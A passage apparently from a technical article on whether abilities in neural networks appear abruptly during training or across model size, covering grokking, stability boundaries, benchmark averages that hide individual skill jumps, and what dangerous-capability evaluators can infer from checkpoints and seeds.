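Every network jumps during training and ends with the right answer, so no width is too small. But someone who stopped all the runs at time 11.5 would see an ability at width 10,000 that is missing at width 1. Stopping at 9.2 instead would change the apparent width threshold by a factor of 100. Induction heads are a less artificial case, since they form abruptly during training but appear in small language models as well as large ones.

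A jump across model scale doesn't imply a jump during training either. Smaller models may lack the capacity for an ability that each larger model develops gradually.

### From a boundary in a diagram to a jump in training

Grokking appears as a sudden change during training, and Rubin and colleagues describe it as a first-order transition in a network's equilibrium state. A boundary between equilibrium states can explain why runs with different settings end in different states, but it doesn't imply that any run will change suddenly.

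The original two-layer chain has a true transition at a weight decay of 1. Two runs on opposite sides of it, with weight decays of 0.9 and 1.1, both start from an output of 1. Their outputs are 0.38 and 0.29 after one unit of time and 0.15 and 0.05 after five, and they settle at 0.1 and 0. Both curves fall fastest at the start and then flatten out, with no plateau or sudden drop. Even within one phase, whether the output jumps during training depends on where it starts. If the run at 0.9 starts from an output of 10⁻¹² instead, the output stays near zero for a long time and reaches half its final value only at about time 127.

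A stability boundary can be misleading in a similar way. The transformer runs at the edge of stability kept training with several curvatures slightly above the limit. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* calls a loss spike a bifurcation only when a parameter is shown to cross a stability threshold. This is a sensible standard for other jumps too.

### From a smooth average to smooth abilities

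Sun and Wang's smooth leaderboard results are evidence only about benchmark scores, which average over many questions. If a benchmark tests 100 separate skills and each appears suddenly at a different size, each jump moves the score by only one point. Minniti and colleagues showed this in a trained network with 64 tasks.

The same problem limits what developers can learn from the pretraining loss. In the example with α = 1, learning the 101st skill lowers the total loss by about 0.00006. Developers watching the loss would not notice when the model learned that skill, even if it were dangerous.

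Gradual learning of every skill would produce the same smooth average, so that curve isn't evidence of hidden jumps either. Finding out whether individual skills jump requires measuring them separately, with several seeds at each size.

### What an evaluator may infer

Suppose a 7-billion-weight model fails a test of some dangerous ability after 2 trillion tokens of training and passes it after 3 trillion. If the run used each piece of text only once, an evaluator can reasonably expect a similar model with the same recipe and learning rate to lack the ability after 1 trillion tokens. The evaluator should still check a second seed, because the time of a jump can vary a lot between runs.

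The evaluator shouldn't conclude that a 3-billion-weight model is safe, because it may learn the same thing after 5 trillion tokens. A negative result just before a jump is also easily overturned, especially if the developer releases the weights, since anyone could then train the model past the jump.

If an ability appears between two model sizes, the most useful check is to train the smaller model for longer on new data. If it then passes, the size threshold depended at least partly on training time. If several seeds still fail after much longer training, a lack of capacity becomes more plausible, though better prompting or further training on the task might still elicit the ability.

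When an ability appears after a change in a hyperparameter or the data mixture, the final models don't show whether it developed suddenly or gradually during training. That requires checkpoints, so developers should save and test them even for runs whose loss looks smooth.

Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast when a skill will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a skill that helps on one token in a million appeared after 100 billion tokens, a skill of similar difficulty that helps on one in ten million might be expected at around 1 trillion. Such forecasts can help developers decide when to test for a skill, but they don't justify skipping a test, because a skill can appear much earlier if the model has already learned its component parts.
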